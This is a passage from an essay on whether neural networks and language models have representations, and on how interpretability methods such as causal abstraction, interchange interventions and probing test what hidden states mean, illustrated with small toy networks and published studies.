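They have a better argument that doesn't depend on this. Imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistics. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. If so, nothing inside the model makes its word "dog" mean *dog*. But this only rules out narrow content. Someone who thinks content depends on history can say the two identical models mean different things,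 just as Oscar and his twin mean different things by "water".

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen take that view and reject the first premise, at least in any demanding form. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel in fact proved. She had never heard of Peano, and her only belief about him is false, but when she repeats the claim she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models also get their words from texts in which those words have a history of use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy has to intend to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. The two sides therefore disagree about how little can count as an intention.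 Mandelkern and Linzen think a general and unconscious intention to take part in the language is enough, and see no clear argument that a model couldn't have one.

Inheritance of this kind gives content to the words a model produces, but it doesn't follow that the dog state inside the model is about dogs. In 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière asked how vectors that a model has learned from text can refer to anything outside text, which they called "the vector grounding problem". They argued that the vectors in some models can do so, especially in models trained further on people's ratings of their answers, because such training creates the right kind of causal and historical connection to the world. Their argument relies on the teleosemantic premise that a history of selection can give an internal state its content. If raters preferred answers that were true of dogs, and the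 dog state helped to produce those answers, the state could acquire the function of carrying information about dogs themselves. On their view, giving a model cameras or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for its vectors to refer to the world.

Yetman asks whether language models have representations at all or only look up stored answers, and offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to be a representation. The state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances vary, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. These conditions partly answer Ramsey's complaint, because a state does not meet them merely by coming between input and output.

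A look-up table cannot deal with inputs unlike those it has stored. In one experiment that Yetman cites, researchers trained a model on moves from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible games. When they tested it on all kinds of games, it made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time. In another, researchers gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour codes with names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When they shifted all the pairings but kept the relations among the colours, so that the model could not have memorised the pairings, it scored 36 per cent. When they shuffled the pairings at random, it scored 13 per cent. These results count strongly against simple look-up, though Yetman adds that behaviour alone can't prove that a system has representations,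 and that we have to look inside it.

Yetman deliberately leaves open what the representations are about, and doesn't require them to be capable of error. For instance, a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map. The dog state might meet all four conditions for dogs, for canines and for the word "dog". We could then be confident that the state is a representation without knowing whether it was wrong about the wolf.

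Landau and Keren press this point against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that models are converging on the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues found that as models get larger and better, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, even when some models work with text and others with images. Landau and Keren object that this agreement doesn't determine what a model's states mean. Two models may both represent dogs as similar to wolves, whether the states they use to process dogs mean *dog*, *dog or wolf*, or something that merely accompanies dogs in the data. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study by Fabian Gröger and colleagues that found much of the agreement disappeared after correcting for chance matches, which become more common as models grow. They assume that what a state means depends on its function, so they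 want researchers to study what a state does for a model in a particular task.

Wu doubts that any of the main theories explains how a system first comes to represent anything. A theory that starts from a state's function in guiding behaviour, for example, may assume that the system already uses its states as representations. Dretske tried to avoid this by arguing that indicators acquire their function through learning, but according to Wu, learning presupposes the right kind of organisation. As an objection to training, this seems too quick, because we can describe how training adjusts weights to reduce an error without assuming that any state in the network already has content. An account that begins there is not obviously circular.

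Wu's paper sets three demanding conditions for the kind of representation that needs explaining. The representation must be about something, the system must use it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and the system's own organisation, not just an outside observer, must treat a false representation as a failure. During training, a bad prediction about a wolf changes the weights, which is at least a response to failure. After training, the same mistake changes no weights, though a model might still correct itself when the next sentence mentions a pack. Whether this self-correction meets the third condition depends on whether the model is correcting a mistake about the animal or only revising its guess about the text.

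## How to test whether a semantic description matches the causal one

If we have settled what a network's hidden units represent, we can describe the network as moving from one meaningful state to the next, as we did for the staircase lamp. But that description may not match the causal process inside the network. To test this, researchers change a hidden state and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

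### Two networks that add up a bill

A network takes in the prices of a starter (a), a main course (b) and a drink (c), and outputs the total bill (y). Someone proposes that it first computes the cost of the food, S = a + b, and then adds the drink, y = S + c. This proposal is a high-level model, a short algorithm in which every variable has a meaning.

Two different networks might fit it. Each has two hidden units, and the output unit adds their values.

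- Network 1: h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c
- Network 2: h₁ = a + c and h₂ = b

Both networks always give the correct total, so we can't tell them apart by their answers, but we can with an interchange intervention. We run the network on one bill, the base, but replace a hidden value with the value it takes for another bill, the source. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7). The source's food costs 4 + 5 = 9 and the base's drink costs 3. If we replace the base's food cost with the source's, the high-level model predicts a total of 9 + 3 = 12.

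| Unit we swap | Its value from the source | Other unit's value from the base | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network 1, h₁ | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Network 2, h₁ | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Network 2, h₂ | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The description is true of Network 1 and false of Network 2. No method of decoding Network 2's hidden layer could recover the cost of the food, because the bills (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) both produce the state (4, 2), although the food costs 3 on the first and 5 on the second.

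*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies networks that perform a task with images. It finds that for any explanation inferred from ordinary behaviour alone, some network fits the same observations but departs from the explanation on at least 36 per cent of the interventions considered. This holds however many observations there are.

### What an exact match requires

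The theory of causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state it for a low-level system L, here the network, and a high-level model H. One function, τ, translates states of L into states of H. Another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The match is exact if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

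τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

We must get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the high-level model. "Run" here means working out the values of all the variables. Mathematicians say that the two routes commute. In Network 1, we can set h₁ to 9, run the network on the base and translate the result as "food 9, drink 3, total 12". If we set S to 9 in the high-level model instead, we get the same three values.

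As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation guarantees that the two models agree under intervention, but not that each high-level variable corresponds to a separate part of the network. A constructive abstraction adds that requirement by assigning each variable its own set of units. The sets can't overlap, but some units may belong to none of them. Network 1 meets this requirement, with S in h₁ and the drink in h₂.

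Researchers can't try every intervention on a large model, so they sample pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the high-level model's. If every price is a whole number from 0 to 9 and all pairs are equally likely, Network 1 scores 100 per cent. Network 2 scores 6.7 per cent if we look for the cost of the food in h₁, and 10 per cent if we look for it in h₂.

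That 10 per cent consists entirely of pairs in which the two starters cost the same. An experimenter who happened to use only such pairs would have given Network 2 a perfect score. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) argues more generally that a single score does not show on which inputs an abstraction fails. According to *PLOT* (2026), a high score supports the proposed alignment for the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) emphasises that the score also depends only on the final output, not on the high-level model's other variables.

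### Variables spread over many units

In the bill networks, each hidden unit has a meaning we can state. Units in trained networks usually have less clear meanings. In one task used by psychologists, someone sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm is to judge each pair separately and then compare the two judgements. Geiger and colleagues describe experiments on a network that had learned this task. The experimenters found no sets of hidden units that corresponded to the two judgements, but the algorithm fitted the network after they rotated the space of a hidden layer.

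An alignment map, such as a rotation, reversibly converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length. To perform a swap, we apply the map to the activations from the base input and the source input, replace some entries in the base's list with the corresponding entries from the source's, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network.

Researchers usually find a map with distributed alignment search. They decide how many entries each high-level variable gets, and a program gradually adjusts the map until the swaps produce the outputs that the high-level model predicts. The search therefore maximises the same agreement that the test measures. Testing on new pairs guards against simple memorisation, but a sufficiently flexible map might still produce the right outputs by doing the task itself.

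### If any map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this worry is justified. If there is no limit on the complexity of the map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different hidden states.
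- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit per layer to spare.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof covers swaps that use values from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers perform. Since a hidden state identifies the input, a map can calculate any variable from it and store the result in its own entry. After a swap, the map has to convert the new list back into a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the assumption about outputs guarantees that such a state exists. The proof doesn't apply to Network 2 because that network loses information, as the bills (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) showed. Large language models come much closer to meeting the assumptions.

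The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested some of those too. On a version of the two-pairs task, a complex map reached over 80 per cent accuracy with a network whose weights were still random. They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has a variable that records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They aligned this algorithm with language models of 31 to 410 million weights. Only the two largest had learned the task, but the score was perfect with untrained models of every size. An untrained model contains no method for finding Juana, so the map must have supplied one.

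Researchers may fail to find a map even when one has been proven to exist. On the two-pairs task, they also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its score stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the most complex maps they used were not powerful enough. In the experiment with names, the maps failed on names that had not occurred in training.

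### Rocks that run programs

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem for physical systems. They argued that on a loose enough definition of running a program, almost anything runs almost any program. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four different temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures "A" and the others "B", the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order.

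David Chalmers answered that the labels must also correctly describe what would have happened under other conditions, such as a different input. If the program's state has several components, each needs its own part of the physical system. The rock meets neither requirement. Chalmers accepts that it can still count as running a trivial program, such as one that always gives the same result.

Geiger and colleagues read the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because causal abstraction already includes demands like Chalmers's. But the theorem is narrower in another respect. It implies that if a network adds up bills and meets the other assumptions, we can say that it does so by any method we like, but it does not imply that a rock adds up bills. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to know what the network's hidden states stand for. It arises because the interpreter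 can invent the correspondence, just as Newman's spoons matched any structure once we could invent relations among them.

Even a simple relabelling can change what a circuit's states mean. Miłkowski (2017), in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, discusses a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage means *true*, the circuit computes "and". If low voltage means *true*, it computes "or", because the output is then false only when both inputs are false. Every intervention gives the expected result on both readings. Miłkowski suggests looking at how the surrounding system uses the circuit, for instance whether a device responds only when two sensors are both active, but he admits that this evidence may not settle which reading is right. A successful interchange test therefore can't establish what the inputs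 and outputs mean, which has to come from one of the sources in the last two sections.

### An idle unit

The obvious way to avoid the problem the theorem raises is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers allow only linear ones, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old numbers. A linear map can't do much of the task by itself, but it can still be misleading, as a small change to Network 2 shows.

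We give the network a third hidden unit, h₃, which copies the price of the starter. Its connection to the output has a weight of zero, so the network calculates the total exactly as before. Now we propose that the cost of the food is h₂ + h₃ and the price of the drink is h₁ − h₃, and keep h₃ as the third entry so that we can reverse the map.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Food (h₂ + h₃) | Drink (h₁ − h₃) | Output (h₁ + h₂) |
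| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 7) | 11 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Base with the source's food cost | 4 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The output is now 12, as the high-level model predicts, and the method works for every pair of bills. But the network still adds the starter to the drink and then the main course. The swap succeeds because the map takes the price of the source's starter from the idle unit and adds it to h₂. This never happens when the network runs normally.

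*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of case in language models. An English model makes a verb agree with its subject in number but not in gender. Suppose we add a unit that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping "man" for "woman" in the combined feature then changes "is" to "are", as if English verbs took a plural form for women. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, the researchers found such features using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching the model's behavior under intervention is necessary for a faithful description but not sufficient.

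### When part of a layer does more than the whole

A pure rotation would not make the false description of the bill network look correct, but rotations can mislead in other networks. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and their weights into the output are 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with x but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, and the third carries x to the output.

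Now suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and we swap along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The source is 4 higher than the base on the first unit, and the swap splits this difference evenly between the two units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap has the same effect on the output as swapping the third unit, even though it leaves that unit unchanged.

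Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They searched for two directions that encode the order of the names, one inside a layer that earlier research had found unimportant for this task and one in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. They swapped the values along each direction between sentences that differed only in that order, and measured how much this reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one in the model's scores. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the wrong name scored higher on average.

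| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the correct name | Cases in which the model chose the wrong name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction inside the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the list between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect later layers | 127.5% | 63.1% |

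Swapping one direction inside the layer had a large effect, but swapping the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. This suggests that the smaller swap produced an effect the layer doesn't normally have. Such directions are easy to find because the layer's 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. The direction between layers kept most of its influence after the researchers removed the part that couldn't affect anything later.

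In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They say that it is simply a fact about the network's geometry, and that 4.2 per cent is too low a score to count as a finding, since their own studies of other models reach about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about the score, arguing that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the choice of name, so one part can matter a great deal without reversing the choice alone.

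Wu and colleagues also apply the removal test to the copying network. They calculate that if we keep only the part of the third unit's direction that can affect the output, the swap from 1 to 5 gives 1.8, so this direction fails too. That figure depends on not rescaling the remaining part to the original length. With rescaling, the output is 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5, since both directions leave the same remainder. Either way, the test doesn't pick out the third unit. Makelov and colleagues grant that the distinction is artificial in this network, because a rotation of the hidden layer would exchange the two directions. Their case is much stronger in GPT-2, where a similar redescription would have to mix numbers from different components.

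### Eighty-five circuits for one lamp

Restricting the map further, to individual units and sets of units, would exclude all rotations but still leave more than one description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", the function of the staircase lamp. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

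The researchers looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85, and the units in each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also searched for places where the network might carry out either of two algorithms for "exclusive or". Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

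Redundancy probably explains part of this, since the staircase needs only two hidden units and this network has six. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though it levelled off after four functions. They also note that their tests are weaker than full causal abstraction, which would have to account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. We can't count the explanations in a large language model, so we don't know how bad the problem is there.

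Some philosophers would not expect a unique answer. Williams and colleagues note that biologists explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and they argue that a way of dividing up a network should be judged by how well it supports prediction and control. That works for explanations at different levels or for different purposes, but Méloux's team held both fixed and still found conflicting explanations of which unit computes what. Any of these explanations will do if we only want to control the lamp, but we need a reason to prefer one if we want to know whether a particular unit represents that both switches are up.

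### What could justify a restriction

In response to the triviality result, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, because we can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's success.

Their example is a circuit for the two-pairs task. One part determines whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part determines whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this by comparing the other two results. With suitably complicated interventions, the circuit behaves as if it had judged each pair separately. On their account it implements that algorithm, but few people would explain its success this way.

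Geiger and colleagues think an explanation should let us predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child who can compare shapes and faces has learned to judge each pair and then compare the judgements. Once the child learns to tell up from down, we would expect them to manage with arrows too. A network is predictable in this way only if new inputs produce the right values in the same internal states. Geiger and colleagues argue that this is likely only if those states are native to how the system works, rather than products of an elaborate map. They cite a 2025 study in which researchers used linear maps to locate variables in language models, which helped predict how the models would behave on variations of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

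This gives linear maps some support, and so does the fact that later units can easily respond to directions. In the experiments with names, the score of linear maps also roughly followed the 410-million-weight model's own progress during training, while the most complex maps scored nearly 100 per cent throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this into a formal argument for linearity, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Some small recurrent networks clearly store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, with a vector's direction representing the symbol and its length representing the position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large language model trained on text. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption about many networks, but a description can match without a linear map.

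Generalisation is a better criterion because it doesn't depend on the shape of the map, and it excludes the maps that failed with new names. However, it doesn't exclude the idle unit, because the alignment that relies on it works for every possible bill. To expose the problem, we have to delete the unit. The network's totals stay the same, but the alignment stops working because it relied on something the network never used. Network 1 has no idle unit. It is much harder to say what a large model doesn't use, because almost everything in it has some slight effect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found it difficult even to define when two directions operate independently.

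Content might also help us choose between maps. Geiger and colleagues adopt an account on which a state represents something only if the state carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can misrepresent the thing. The last condition conflicts with the demand for an exact match. Suppose Network 1 has a fault, so that h₁ is 10 instead of 9 when the starter costs 4 and the main course costs 5. The high-level model "add the food, then the drink" no longer fits perfectly. A model that does fit has a variable for "the cost of the food, or one more than that if the prices are 4 and 5", but if h₁ represents that quantity, it never misrepresents it.

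This is the disjunction problem applied to algorithms. We can say that the network got the cost of the food wrong only if we prefer the description that fits the network less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to do so. The simpler algorithm may be a better guide to new cases, or the larger system may treat the faulty result as an error and tend to correct it.

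## Information that is present and information that is used

Geiger and colleagues require, among other things, that a representation carry information and that the system use it. Researchers test for these two conditions with different methods, and the results often disagree.

### What a probe measures

The usual way to test whether a hidden layer carries some piece of information is to train a probe, a small classifier whose input is the layer's activations. To probe a language model for tense, for example, we run a few thousand sentences through the trained model without changing its weights, save the layer's activations for each sentence, and label them "past" or "present". We then train the probe to find one weight per unit such that the weighted sum of the activations is above zero for past-tense sentences and below zero for present-tense ones. Finally, we test the probe on new sentences,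 half of them in the past tense. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so a score of 90 per cent means that the activations carry information about tense and that a weighted sum can extract it.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) explains that researchers usually keep probes simple because a complex probe might learn to do the task itself. A powerful enough probe could work out the tense from almost any record of the words. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on a control version of the task with arbitrary labels and seeing how much worse it does. A later unit computes a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, so it could respond to anything such a probe can find.

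A probe can recover information from a layer even if no later unit uses it. In the bill network, the idle unit h₃ copies the price of the starter but has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe can recover that price perfectly by giving h₃ a weight of 1 and the other units 0. It can also recover the price of the drink, as h₁ − h₃, although the network uses only the sum of the two prices. The probe is trained on activations and labels, not the weights that lead out of the layer, so its score would be the same if h₃ determined the whole bill.

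### Readable but idle

Trained networks carry unused information too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks decide. They then used other sentences to probe the networks for tense. For one type of network, the probe identified tense correctly 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

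Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with, which another program had learned from other text. When the networks started with random word vectors, the probes scored only 61 to 64 per cent, but the choice of training data still made almost no difference. The researchers also set an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They put the letter *c*, which had no bearing on the answer, into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less of this information, which suggests that networks tend to keep unneeded information if they have room for it.

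A more direct test is to remove the information and see how the model's predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe for some property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did much better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how often BERT still gave the right word. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

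| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Always guessing the commonest label | Right word after removal | Right word after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, such as noun or verb | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

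The intact model gave the right word about 94 per cent of the time, so removing the phrase boundaries did no harm. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much the property mattered.

BERT's accuracy was so high because the word it had to predict was visible in the input. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, the intact model was right 57.7 per cent of the time. Removing information about where phrases start then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, slightly more than random removal did. So BERT made some use of this information. The method removes only what linear probes can find, and the researchers removed it just before the final prediction. They suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier processing.

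Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to predict the right closing bracket in strings such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the networks' accuracy. These networks also have attention, a mechanism that brings in information from earlier items in the string. When the researchers blocked the one attention link between a closing bracket and its partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random link.

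Further interventions showed that the readable directions, which had seemed unused, help determine where the attention goes. The network probably uses them for this and does not need them afterwards. To show that a network never uses some information, an experimenter would have to remove it at every stage.

Researchers have found the same gap in larger models. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe could tell two kinds of task apart at every layer of Chameleon-7B, which processes text and images, but changing the activations along the direction that separates the tasks had its largest effect at layer 5. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features most closely aligned with a probe for truth need not be the ones that drive a model's behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability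 Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a similar finding in humans. Many areas of the visual system carried readable information about the kind of thing a person was looking at, but only some of those areas predicted how the person categorised it.

### Counting squares

A network can also use information that a probe has trouble finding. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, looked for both this mismatch and its reverse in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and keeps a separate activation pattern, called a token, for each patch. A summary token gathers information from the others, and the network's answer comes from it. They trained the network to count one to ten black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do perfectly.

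They then trained probes to read the count from single tokens at each layer, and ran interchange interventions on single tokens. For example, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and another contained only the square. While the network processed the one-shape image, they replaced the square's token with the one from the two-shape image. If that token represented only the square, the answer should have stayed at one.

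| Token | Layers | Could a probe read the count? | Did the swap change the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape | Final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Summary | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| Summary | Final | Yes | Yes |

In the middle layers, copying the square's token changed the answer from one to two. In the final layers, the count could be read accurately from the shape tokens, but they no longer affected the answer because the summary token had stopped taking in information from them. In this way they were like the idle unit in the bill network. Huang and Chang saw similar patterns in 20 pairs of images.

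Their middle-layer result is harder to interpret. In one test with three shapes, they copied the rectangle's token into a run on an image that contained only the rectangle. The answer went from one to two but never reached three. The token may therefore carry a rough signal, such as that there is more than one shape, rather than the exact count in a format the probe missed. The probe's task was also harder, because it had to distinguish ten counts, while the swap only had to change the answer from one to two. The experiment shows that tokens can affect the answer even when a probe can't read the count from them, but it doesn't show that the network used a hidden count.

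A clearer case is the small recurrent networks from the last section, which mark a symbol's position by the size of the signal. Storing the digits 3 and 7 as the single number 37 is similar. No linear function of that number can pick out the second digit, because it would have to give the same result for 37 and 47 but a different one for 38, which lies between them. But a network that outputs the 3 and then subtracts 30 is left with the 7. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports that networks with 48 or 64 hidden units found only a layered solution of this kind. Larger ones learned to store the symbol at each position in its own set of directions, where a linear probe could find it.

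### Large signals and small ones

Even when information is both used and readable, researchers may overlook it because it accounts for little of the variance in the network's activity. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss a network that learned to report two unrelated facts about its input. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to determine the easy one, while the hard one required a complicated non-linear calculation. The network made no mistakes on either when given new inputs. In the last hidden layer, the easy fact accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in activity, and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

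A layer with two units can show how this happens. Suppose the first unit is 3 or −3, depending on the easy fact, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on the hard one. The output depends only on whether each value is positive or negative, so it is equally accurate about both facts. But the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 9 for the first unit and 1 for the second, so the easy fact accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance. Two patterns that differ only in the hard fact are 2 apart, while any two that differ in the easy fact are at least 6 apart.

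This affects every method that compares networks by the distances between their patterns, including the one that Laakso and Cottrell applied to colours. Lampinen and colleagues report that a network trained on both an easy task and a hard one looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard task. In some tests, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy tasks. If patterns get their meaning from their relations to one another, these results make it hard to say which relations matter, because the network depends on the small distances as much as on the large ones.

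The experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which also investigated the causes. Networks usually learn easy features before hard ones, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the activity. Training a network on the hard task first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another cause is that a network may be able to compute a non-linear feature in several ways, as with the staircase lamp. One arrangement of hidden units gives the same pattern when only the first switch is up as when only the second is. The other arrangement tells those cases apart but gives the same pattern when both switches are up as when both are down. Each network loses a distinction that the other keeps, so we can't translate all of one network's states into the other's.

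A linear probe could find the hard fact in the last hidden layer, because the output unit computes it with a weighted sum, but someone would first have to think of looking for it. Interventions don't solve this problem, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, because researchers generally choose what to change with the same methods that favour large signals. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the effects of others, making that feature look like the only cause.

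### A lamp controlled by encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues also discuss homomorphic encryption, a way to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, compares it to a locked glovebox. A jeweller puts gold and diamonds in the box, and workers can use the gloves to make a ring, but only the jeweller has the key to take it out.

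He describes a simple version that uses whole numbers, and it can run the staircase lamp. The key is a secret odd number, here 101. To encrypt the position of a switch, we:

1. choose a small number at random, odd if the switch is up and even if it is down;
2. add a random multiple of 101.

If the switch is up, we might choose 3 and add 7 × 101 = 707, which gives 710. To decrypt 710, we subtract the nearest multiple of 101, which is 707. This leaves 3, which is odd, so the switch is up.

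A machine without the key can now work out whether the lamp should be on by adding the two encrypted numbers. This also adds the small numbers inside them, and the sum of those small numbers is odd exactly when one is odd and the other is even.

| Bottom switch | Top switch | Bottom, encrypted | Top, encrypted | Sum | Remainder | Lamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down | down | 307 | 406 | 713 | 6 | off |
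| up | down | 710 | 511 | 1221 | 9 | on |
| down | up | 810 | 207 | 1017 | 7 | on |
| up | up | 910 | 613 | 1523 | 8 | off |

All four sums are odd, so an onlooker learns nothing from whether a sum is odd or even until they subtract the right multiple of 101. The size of an encrypted number doesn't help either, and the same position gets a different number each time. A linear probe trained on thousands of these numbers should do no better than guessing.

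Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives "and", because a product is odd only if both factors are odd. A machine that can do "exclusive or" and "and" can compute anything an ordinary computer can. In this simple version, the remainders grow at each step, and decryption becomes unreliable once they exceed half the key. Gentry's full scheme overcomes this limit and uses keys far too long to guess, unlike the key 101 used here.

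Even without the key, we could find out which number carries the position of the bottom switch. Suppose we replace 710 in the second row with 307 from the first row, where the bottom switch is down. The new sum is 307 + 511 = 818, which leaves a remainder of 10, so the lamp goes off, as it should with both switches down. The intervention works even though no simple probe could find the information. The machine responds systematically to the position of each switch without containing a recognisable symbol for it, which is an extreme case of what Smolensky claimed for tensor products.

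This shows what is possible, but it is a poor guide to what trained networks are like. Computing this way is generally too slow to be practical, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such computational demands may push learning systems towards simpler formats.

### What should count as representing

How we judge these cases depends on what we require of a representation. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose the most generous definition: a state represents whatever a given readout procedure recovers from it, regardless of what caused the state. If someone sees a rope but reports a snake, and we take the report as the readout, the state of their visual cortex represents a snake and so misrepresents the rope.

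They illustrate the definition with image networks. They recorded a network's activations for a picture, added noise, and then searched for the image whose activations were closest to the noisy ones. In the lower layers of a network called VGG19, the noisy activations could correlate at only 0.3 with the originals while the recovered image still correlated at over 0.9 with the original picture. By this definition, a wide range of activation patterns represents the same picture, including patterns the picture would never have produced.

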